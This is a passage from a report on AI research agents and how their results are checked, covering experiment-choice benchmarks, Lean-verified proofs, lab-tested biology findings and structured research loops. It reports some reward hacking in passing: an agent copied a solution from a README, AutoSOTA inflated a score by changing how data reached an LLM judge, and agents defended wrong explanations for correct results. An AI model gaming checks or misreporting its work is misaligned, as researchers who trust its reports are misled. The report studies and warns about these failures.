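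Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced reviewers compare 33 of the system's papers with the human papers they built on, looking for signs that the work was worth doing. The reviewers rated the two groups equal overall, but preferred the system's experiments and slightly preferred the human papers' methods. This is some evidence of quality, though a good conference paper can report an incremental improvement that matters little.

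### Do agents choose good experiments?

People who doubt that agents can do research often say that agents lack "taste", meaning they can run experiments but don't know which ones are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability directly with eight new machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the tasks private so that models could not have seen the answers.

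Two agents split the work, to separate judgment from programming skill. The model under test described experiments in words and interpreted the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it. The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and had the same budget of 40 hours on one processor. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard to beat.

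The multiplier compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 70 after 40 hours, and the model first reaches 70 after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes at 60 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 60 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over six runs per task and then over tasks, using a geometric mean so that a 2 and a 0.5 cancel out. For the newest models, they first measure against an earlier model and then convert the result into expert units, because a direct comparison with the expert can't measure improvement beyond the expert's final score.

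Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks, one of which the model refused, and results varied greatly between them. But even the lower end is above the best expert attempt. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

These results also help explain what has changed since ResearchGym, because 20 models did the same tasks with the same budget. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result has doubled about every 15 months. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result, with less improvement in surpassing it.

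On a well-defined problem with quick feedback, the best agent now chooses experiments more efficiently than strong human researchers do. The claim that agents lack research judgment is therefore too broad. However, Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so their results don't test King's view that people are better at choosing important questions.

The advantage may also depend on having a clear score. On four of the tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring function and the validation data, so the agent had to work out how to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never tried this harder version, so 0.54 is a lower limit on how the model would compare with them. In almost every run, the agents built their own test data. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that matched its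 guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

Experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between repeat runs, and they ignored any later gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. The final scores are fairly trustworthy despite this, because they come from test data the agent never saw, and an automated auditor flagged none of the submissions that the leading models chose as final. But an agent that skips repeat runs can produce a good program and be wrong about which of its changes helped.

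Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The latest models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last) and the best accuracy that random variation allows. An agent that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use computing time to run it.

### A better setting or an explanation

A tuned setting and an explanation can raise a score by the same amount. If the bird program does better when it ignores sound below 450 hertz than below 500, that setting is useful but might stop working with a different microphone. The claim that wind noise causes the mistakes is an explanation, which the group can test on windy and still recordings.

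These loops mostly tune or combine known techniques. According to Plushcap's summary, the leading models in the NanoGPT runs generally found known techniques rather than fundamentally new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions by originality. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a component that did not exist in the literature. Tuned submissions were the majority in runs with a multiplier below 0.5, and composed submissions were the majority at every level above that. None of the submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

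The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified, so they too mostly combined known components, at least when they had 40 hours of computing and a score to improve. The results show that an agent can beat experts on a fixed score without inventing anything, but they don't show that agents are less inventive than people.

Nam and colleagues compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, an earlier agent that adjusts published code to improve one target number. Both worked on a model that classifies medical time series. AutoSOTA widened the network and slightly softened the training labels, a standard technique, and reported a 4.45% gain in accuracy. ScientistTwo proposed a new network design that beat the original on five of six measures. Its ablation then showed that most of the gain came from softening the labels and from another standard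 technique, and the system rejected its own result, whereas AutoSOTA counted a similar improvement as a success.

On another paper, AutoSOTA improved its score by changing how the data was presented to a language-model judge, without changing the model under study. The gain disappeared when AutoSOTA ran the evaluation again. ScientistTwo's developers chose these comparisons, so the comparisons naturally favor their system. But ScientistTwo's insistence on a new mechanism led to smaller gains. On the four papers from this conference that both systems improved, its median gain was 2.2% and AutoSOTA's was 5.0%, although the two often measured different things.

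Ablation can show which component produced a gain, but not why it works. ScientistTwo's method for detecting unfamiliar images began with five components, each meant to fix a specific weakness of the published method. After poor results, the agent removed or reworked all five, including the two that gave the method its name, Procrustes-DS. In the final version, the first two changes helped on the hardest test set but slightly raised the average share of missed images, from 4.17% in the agent's rerun of the published method to 4.48%. Adding the last component lowered it to 2.17%. The agent responded sensibly to its evidence, but the original reasoning for the method had mostly failed, and the new reasoning came after the results. A fair test of the new reasoning would need new data and a prediction made in advance.

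The weak-to-strong project came closer to an explanation when its methods failed to transfer. The method that failed on code relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 also relied on the model's preferences before training, and they again blamed a weak signal. If they are right, researchers can predict whether such a method will help by checking the model's guesses before training it. This explanation is more useful than a score of 0.97 on one dataset, but the researchers worked it out themselves after the agents had finished.

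Agents sometimes make predictions of this kind when they have more time to think. Jaffe and Sherburn changed their harness so that Opus 5.0 had to keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the experiment ended. The model then commonly wrote down numerical predictions and the results that would make it abandon an experiment, and it searched the literature much more widely. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

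## Discoveries checked by proof software or laboratory experiment

A benchmark score can rise through luck or a shortcut, so people have to retest it before trusting it. A mathematical proof is easier to trust because software can check every step and will produce the same result each time. Laboratory experiments also test an agent's ideas independently, but they take weeks, cost money and usually answer only part of the question.

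### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an agent writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules of logic.

For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number, starts with a = 2m and b = 2n. It has to supply a number that gives a + b when doubled, and m + n works because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The kernel accepts that last step because Lean's library already contains a proof of the distributive rule. If the agent had offered m × n instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof, however convincing the accompanying explanation.

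Lean lets people mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add new assumptions, which helps them write long proofs in pieces. An agent could hide an unproved step this way, but Lean can list everything a finished proof assumes. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, could also have a bug, so programmers have written independent versions that can recheck the same proof.

Proof checkers matter most for unreliable agents. Worthless ideas that pass an ordinary significance test by luck can outnumber the good ones, but a proof checker accepts practically no false proofs. Lean's verdict "takes trust in the model out of the equation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Incorrect attempts waste computing time, but even if only one attempt in a million is correct, one that passes is almost certainly correct, however many the agent makes.

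### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time, called blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

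People chose the problem. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They then steered the search in several ways:

- They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others to prove that flows can break down.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction (the Euler equations) in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
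- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.
- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

The successful group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

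The agents found the final construction, but according to Quanta Magazine, they relied heavily on a technique by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. In the original technique, combining the solutions made the outside force too rough to meet the conditions of the prize problem. The agents appear to have found a way to keep the force smooth.

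People therefore specified the question precisely and gave the agents wide freedom in how to answer it. Agents could try any number of failed approaches without making the final theorem less trustworthy. Without a reliable check, the groups asked to prove smoothness and the groups asked to prove breakdown might both have returned convincing arguments.

### A proof that nobody yet understood

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about satisfying many constraints at once. For example, every point in a network might need a color, and every link might have a rule by which the color at one end determines the color at the other. If some coloring obeys all the rules, a computer can easily find it by picking a color for one point, following the links, and trying another color for that point if it meets a contradiction.

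Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when no coloring obeys every rule. With enough colors, it would be NP-hard even to tell networks where some coloring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where no coloring obeys more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If he is right, then for many practical problems it is also NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give.

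On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof that had a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that people had understood almost none of the released proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the conjecture the proof addressed, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra to state one of the central claims clearly, the model had to combine pieces from all over the paper.

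The AI seems to have devised the method itself. Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new code, a way of writing a solution with enough redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. She called it "alien craziness" and still thinks a more natural proof may exist. It is unclear how much OpenAI's researchers steered the work.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the Unique Games conjecture, heard a rumor on September 11 that OpenAI might publish the proof any day. Minzer and two other computer scientists then rushed out a milestone result of their own.

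### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if they are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. If whoever writes the statement overlooks these conventions, it can be far easier to prove than the intended one. An agent rewarded for any proof that passes could exploit this, much as an agent in Fei and colleagues' benchmark copied an exact solution from the README.

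Checking the statement is still much easier than checking the proof. The theorem fits in a paragraph, although a reader also has to check the definitions it uses. The written version of the Navier–Stokes argument, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, runs to well over a hundred pages.

People also have to decide which statement they care about. The official prize problem allows an outside force, and OpenAI's proof uses one, so it does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge separately proved in November, with heavy AI assistance, that it can, as Terence Tao (November 2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

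A correct proof may also repeat a known result. According to SiliconANGLE, in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers.

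A proof checker also doesn't measure a result's importance. The Navier–Stokes result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. Mathematicians value it because it is surprising that such simple laws allow blowup. The Unique Games proof settles whether the conjecture is true, but researchers will have to study the proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere.

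Credit for the Navier–Stokes work is in dispute. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster, of New York University, had announced results on closely related problems with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen it. Its announcement allowed a small possibility that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The company later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*

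Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the more practical concern of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on their unpublished discoveries.

### Searching for an example

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, replaces the proof checker with an automatic scorer. It searches for a mathematical object or an algorithm in four steps:

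1. People write a starting program and a second program that scores results.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
3. The scorer runs each new program and measures what it produces.
4. Promising programs join a varied population, from which later rounds draw.

Unlike hill-climbing, this lets a program that is slightly worse but different survive long enough to lead somewhere better.

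The best-known result is a faster way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. A method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Anyone can expand the formulas and confirm that they always give the right product. Because the count of 48 doesn't depend on chance, it needs no adjustment for the number of attempts, unlike a record from repeated training runs. State of AI Report classifies the result as narrow but verifiable.

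People did a lot of the work before the search began. A scorer can reward only what its author knew how to measure. In the blog essay *AI discovers "X"*, tarun360 argues that people's role was central because they chose the problems and decided how to represent them.

Elliptic curves show another limit. These are equations such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. A geometric rule combines known solutions into new ones. The rank is the number of independent solutions that can generate infinitely many others this way, and it is 1 for this equation.

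Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for a curve's rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine (November 2026) reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. To show that a curve has rank at least 32, a search only has to produce 32 solutions that a short calculation can confirm are independent.

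Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and they can't find out by collecting examples. A curve of rank 33 would beat the record, but the limit could still be 33 or 50, or there could be no limit. Answering the question takes a proof about all curves, and a scorer that rewards higher ranks doesn't measure an agent's progress toward one.

### Accuracy without a proof checker

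Proof software cannot check most scientific claims. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate result costs almost nothing and is often immediate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, shows how accuracy varies with the type of claim. People give it a dataset and a goal. For up to 12 hours it alternates between analyzing data and reading papers, keeping what it learns in a shared store, and then writes a report that links each statement to code or a publication. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had experts assess 102 statements from three reports:

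| Type of statement | Example (invented) | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Gene A is more active in the treated cells | 85.5% |
| Literature | Earlier studies link gene A to inflammation | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | The treatment works by activating gene A | 57.9% |
| All | | 79.4% |

Interpretive statements matter most for discovery because they contain the new explanations. The overall figure doesn't show their weakness. An expert can check an analysis by rerunning the code and a literature claim by reading the paper, but an interpretation combines several pieces of evidence and may need a new experiment to check. The 57.9% figure for interpretations comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even with that uncertainty, a reader shouldn't act on one of these interpretations without further evidence.

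Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three matched findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system did not access during its run, which is useful evidence that it can reach the same conclusions as human researchers. The other four were new, so there were no earlier findings to compare them with.

### What a laboratory test can establish

Some experiments give results almost as clear as a proof checker's. For example, a laboratory can measure whether a binder, a small protein designed to attach to a chosen target, does attach to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested binders designed by Claude, and that some attached several times more tightly than the best previously published binder. The tests still take weeks, and a protein that binds well may be useless as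 a medicine.

Drug studies involve longer chains of inference. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposed treatments for an aggressive blood cancer. Researchers tested selected candidates on four lines of cancer cells. One compound, KIRA6, worked best on one line and less well on two others. These results justify more experiments, but tests on cells in a dish can't show whether a drug is safe or effective in people.

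Robin, a system that also interprets experimental data, repeated the cycle of proposing experiments and interpreting their results. While looking for treatments for a form of age-related vision loss, it proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After initial experiments, it recommended measuring which genes became more active in cells treated with a particular compound. One was ABCA1, which helps move fats out of cells. Robin then suggested two more drugs, and researchers later found that one of them, ripasudil, also raised ABCA1 activity. Seeing the increase twice makes the gene worth studying, but Thakur describes the original result as a clue to how the treatment works, not proof.

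### An enzyme with no known function

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The agents searched for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that scientists widely use as tools.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. People wrote one research brief and supplied a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 then worked without human input for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people.

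An agent made the main finding while exploring a side question. It was reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria when it noticed evenly spaced repeats. Before reporting them, it counted the repeats and searched known systems and published papers for matches. Anthropic's team named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

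A narrower search might have missed the repeat arrays reported in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that ordinary software sorts sequences by features that people choose in advance, so it overlooks other anomalies. They specified an enzyme family but didn't tell the agents to look for repeats. This is some evidence against the idea that a looser scope makes findings worse, although it is one success from one search.

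The laboratory check covered only part of the idea. Anthropic's scientists found that cells transcribe the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats are active during infection. The team had not shown that the enzyme works or acts on these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus.

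People chose the enzyme family, wrote the brief, reviewed the reports and did the experiments. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, still called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology, according to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. On this view, the discovery comes when someone works out what the system does, so ART is a promising lead but not yet a discovery. Anthropic agrees that ART's function is unknown. The objection is weaker as a judgment of the agents' work, because important research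 has often begun when people noticed something odd, such as the repeats that led to CRISPR.

The finding may not have been new either. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and he wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

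If both groups found the pattern independently, Mestre's claim makes ART less novel but adds to the evidence that it is real. The agents' literature search couldn't have ruled out unpublished work. Yoon and colleagues report that the agent recognized the repeats directly in the DNA, based on the session transcripts. That supports independence but doesn't prove it, since a model that had learned of the pattern might also notice it more quickly.

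### The price of a check

The cost of checking determines how reliable an agent needs to be. Suppose a test detects a correct idea 80% of the time. On average, finding one correct idea then costs

cost of one test / (share of ideas that are correct × 0.8)

The table uses invented prices and leaves out the cost of generating ideas and of following up false positives.

| Share of ideas that are correct | Cost per find at $1 a test | Cost per find at $10,000 a test |
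|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $12.5 million |
| 5% | $25 | $250,000 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $25,000 |

An agent that is almost always wrong can still be useful when a test costs $1, but at $10,000 a test, most laboratories couldn't afford to check all its ideas, so its value depends on how well it ranks them before testing. The 19 reports from Anthropic's agents were useful partly because people could read all of them. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that a large volume of hypotheses could hold science back if researchers cannot reliably check them at scale.

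A project can be expensive even when its results are cheap to check. The work on Navier–Stokes, for example, cost millions of dollars. But a company can buy more computing to search for a proof, which it can't do to make cells grow faster.

When feedback is delayed, an agent can also build on its mistakes before they are corrected. A programming error can show up within seconds, but a 12-hour Kosmos run ends long before a new laboratory experiment could correct a mistaken interpretation, so one early mistake can shape the rest of the run and the report.

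## Experiments that change the agent's freedom or add safeguards

A fair test of whether tight scope prevents drift would give the same agent the same problem several times and change only how much the agent may decide. Comparing a proof search with a drug study can't isolate the effect of scope, because the two differ in almost everything. A few researchers have come closer to a fair test by keeping the problem the same and changing the instructions, the required records or the checks. Their studies are small, and most changed several things at once.

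### A research loop built around written predictions

The most detailed of these studies is Zhang and colleagues' robot-navigation project at Caltech. Their first loop, modeled on autoresearch, drifted into making minor refinements. They then rebuilt it so that every experiment had to start from a falsifiable prediction.

The agents' task was to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of tree-like obstacles. The robot trains at one obstacle density and then faces six densities, the highest of them four times as crowded as in training. The score is a weighted average of its success rates, from the sparsest forest (S₁) to the densest (S₆):

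score = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + 1.5 S₄ + 2 S₅ + 2.5 S₆) / 9

A robot scores 65 if it succeeds 95% of the time in the three sparsest forests and 50% of the time in the three densest. An agent therefore gains very little by fine-tuning for familiar conditions.

Before each experiment, an agent fills in an experiment card with the motivation, the expected result and the result that would refute the hypothesis. Once the experiment runs, nobody may change these entries. Agents later add the scores, an analysis that separates findings from interpretation, and the next open question. Each experiment may change only one thing about an earlier configuration.

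Separate agents search the literature, propose experiments, write code, fix bugs and analyze results. The agents that write and fix code don't help decide the direction of the research, and a reviewing agent checks the code against the card and the project's rules before anything runs. The rules bar agents from changing the sensor, the physics, the test, the robot's walking controller, the core of its neural network or the training density. Agents can change most other things, including the demonstrations the robot learns from.

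Each experiment runs on one seed first, then on two more unless the first run crashes, scores below 10% or, in streams that look for entirely new methods, clearly refutes the hypothesis. An earlier rule repeated only runs that scored close to the baseline. The researchers dropped it because large gains and losses most need checking.

The last component is an oracle called kkanbu, a program that answers questions about research direction as one particular researcher would. It draws on 54 statements about what makes research worthwhile, most of them distilled from interviews. One is "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result". Agents consult the oracle when they choose what to read, which experiment to run, what to analyze and which question to pursue next.

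To find out what the oracle contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with and without it, each time in eleven parallel streams:

| | With the oracle | Without the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that refuted their hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Best score with a filter added after training | 92.4 | None tried |
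| Rule violations found in an audit | 0 | 0 |

The filter, which slows the robot when it is heading for an obstacle, raised one trained robot's score from 87.5 to 92.4. The researchers reported the best of five filter settings, but scores varied so little between seeds that this choice probably added less than a point. Only the loop with the oracle tried anything like this. The oracle seems to have widened the search without improving the best trained result.

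The agents also kept to their predictions when a change raised the score by less than they had predicted. In one stream without the oracle, a braking reward had to add at least 3 points to meet the prediction on the card. It added 2.6, and the agents recorded the hypothesis as falsified, although an ordinary hill-climbing loop would have kept the change as an improvement.

"Falsified" here means the gain was smaller than predicted, so the braking reward may still help. With the oracle, a similar reward added 2.3 points. But the researchers measured both gains against the same baseline, which came from a single training run. If that run scored low by chance, both gains are too high.

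The share of refuted hypotheses is also only a rough measure of honesty, because an agent that sets ambitious targets will refute more of its hypotheses than one that sets easy targets, whether or not the hypotheses were worth testing. Still, the figures show that the agents recorded some failures.

### How two failures led to the training data

The best trained robot came from a stream whose first two experiments failed. In this stream, a student network learned to imitate an expert program that could see the whole map. It started from a score of 78.7.

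1. The agents rewarded the student for acting consistently when the obstacles became denser. The score fell to 74.0. Their analysis found that the student had become more consistent by reacting only half as strongly to its sensor, so it turned away from obstacles less.
2. They gave the student more capacity and a stronger incentive to react. This failed too, and they concluded that a student can't learn a response that its teacher hardly ever shows.
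3. The fault lay in the demonstrations. In about 8.65 million frames, the expert's sideways speed was exactly zero, which means that it turned but never sidestepped. The agents added sidestepping and braking to the expert, regenerated the demonstrations and retrained the same student. The score rose to 91.0.

A loop that selected changes only by score would have discarded the first two experiments, possibly without any investigation of why they failed. Here, examining the failures led to an explanation, which correctly predicted that better demonstrations would help the same student.

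A failure elsewhere in the project fits the explanation. Another type of robot controller plans waypoints and drives toward them, but its software can't move the robot sideways. When the agents trained it on similar evasive demonstrations, its score fell sharply to 8.1, though they ran only one seed. The explanation is still incomplete because the new demonstrations added both sidestepping and braking, and nobody tested how much each contributed.

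This case also helps to separate the parts of "tight scope". The rules fixed the test, which made the improvement measurable, but let the agents change the training data. Tightening the scope by fixing the data too would have kept the agents from acting on their diagnosis and reaching their best result.

The diagnosis took longer than necessary. About seven of the streams without the oracle identified the expert as the problem before any of them acted on it. Agents without the oracle also tried the same kind of braking reward in four experiments across three streams. With the oracle, a lesson from one stream reached another within a day.

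The oracle may not explain this result. The researchers froze its 54 statements before the run, and it kept no memory between sessions, so it probably received lessons from other streams through records that the agents supplied. A shared list of failed ideas might have worked just as well.

### Did the structure prevent the drift?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cards and restricted agents alone are enough to stop a loop from chasing the score. Their experiment can't establish this, because both versions of the loop had them. The loop that drifted was an earlier system with a different setup, and they give no figures for how often it drifted.

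The written brief could also explain the difference. It told every agent in both versions that the goal was understanding and that a higher score was only a test of it. It also ruled out tuning that only improved the score. That instruction might have prevented polishing even without the cards. Testing this would require running the same brief with and without the cards.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different researcher operated each version, so differences in skill or habit could look like effects of the oracle. They also planned a version that replaced the oracle with a fixed written summary of the same preferences, but never built it. That version would have shown whether agents need to consult an oracle or only need to read what the researcher values.

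The project is good evidence that agents can do hypothesis-driven work over several experiments when the test is fixed and they have a wide choice of methods, but whether the cards caused this is still unknown.

### The same problem with more or less guidance

A physics experiment comes closer to changing the agent's freedom directly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. They can, because a muon produces a sharp burst of early light, while an electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. A larger share of a muon's light therefore arrives within one nanosecond of the first photon.

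Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the problem 20 times, five times with each of four sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Defended a wrong explanation | What the agents chose to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | None chose the early-light measure |
| Open question with five required steps, including a challenge to the conclusions | 0 of 5 | Mostly the number of photons |
| The right measure, with the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | All used the early-light measure correctly |
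| Background containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | Various; all five rejected the false claim |

The three mistaken agents correctly saw that early light mattered, but they measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own duration. An electron event produces about eight times as many photons as a muon event at close range, so it is more likely to include a very late one. If nearly all its light arrives within 10 nanoseconds but one stray photon arrives at 80, the first quarter of the event lasts 20 nanoseconds and includes almost all the photons.

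At 10 meters, this measure gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which looked like a clear difference. The agents attributed it to electrons producing a sharper early burst. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, the opposite of what the agents claimed. At 25 meters, where both particles produced only a few photons, the difference on the agents' own measure disappeared.

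Eulig calls this pattern "correct answer, wrong mechanism". The measure separated the particles at close range, so the agents would have earned full marks on a benchmark that tested only that distance. But a physicist who trusted the agents' explanation would have expected the measure to work where it fails.

The most tightly scoped agents received the answer as well as the question. Their success shows that agents can carry out and check an analysis that someone else devised, but not that narrower instructions lead to more discoveries.

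The effect of the five required steps is also uncertain. If the instructions made no difference, a gap as large as three of five versus none of five would still appear by chance about one time in six. The agents given the steps also had fixed distances to test, including 25 meters, where the misleading measure fails. An agent that chose to count photons and offered no explanation could not be wrong about the explanation. The five steps didn't help two Gemini 2.5 models, which both defended wrong explanations.

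Eulig proposes a low-effort safeguard that tests the agent's explanation instead of its result. Someone uses the explanation to predict what happens under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it, then checks the prediction against the data. For example, one Gemini agent claimed that electron light always spreads out more than muon light, but its own results at 20 and 25 meters showed the reverse.

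The study includes eight attempts by the Gemini models, and this check exposed four of its seven wrong explanations. Exposing the other three required knowing the right measure in advance, which is impossible for a real discovery. Eulig designed the checks after classifying the attempts and was the only person who classified them, so the checks' success rate on new cases is unknown. Passing does not prove an explanation correct, but any that fails needs attention before anyone builds on it.

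### When open-ended tasks scored higher

In *AI-Researcher* (2025), Tang, Xia and colleagues built a system that reads papers, develops a method, tests it and writes a report. They also built a benchmark, Scientist-Bench, from published machine-learning papers. In guided tasks, the agent received a paper's central idea, references and datasets, while in open-ended tasks it had to find its own idea from the references and datasets alone.

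Five language models compared each of the agent's papers with the human one. A score of zero means equal quality, and a negative score means the agent's paper was worse. All five models gave the open-ended papers a higher average score. Tang and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions may restrict the system's creativity.

But the two sets of papers weren't comparable. The guided set had 22 papers. The researchers describe the open-ended set as five papers, although their percentages imply six comparisons. Half of those comparisons concerned recommendation systems, which made up less than a quarter of the guided set. Most graders also scored the guided papers in that field relatively well. The middle column below shows the guided averages recalculated as if both sets had the same mix of fields.

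| Grader | Guided | Guided, with the same mix of fields | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| o1-mini | −1.09 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| o3-mini | −1.51 | −1.49 | −1.22 |
| Claude 3.5 | −1.58 | −1.34 | −0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 | −1.70 | −1.31 | −0.95 |

The mix of fields accounts for about two-fifths of the average advantage, and for all of the advantage under one grader. The rest of the average advantage depends on a few papers.

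Grading by language models could explain some or all of the remaining difference. Ratings varied far more between graders than between the two kinds of task. GPT-4o rated 82% of the guided papers comparable to human work, while o3-mini and Claude 3.5 rated 14% comparable. The graders' agreement that open-ended work was better is still some evidence, because one unusual grader couldn't have produced it. But they may share a bias. They rated motivation and innovation as well as methods and experiments, and an agent that picks its own idea can pick one that is easy to present well.

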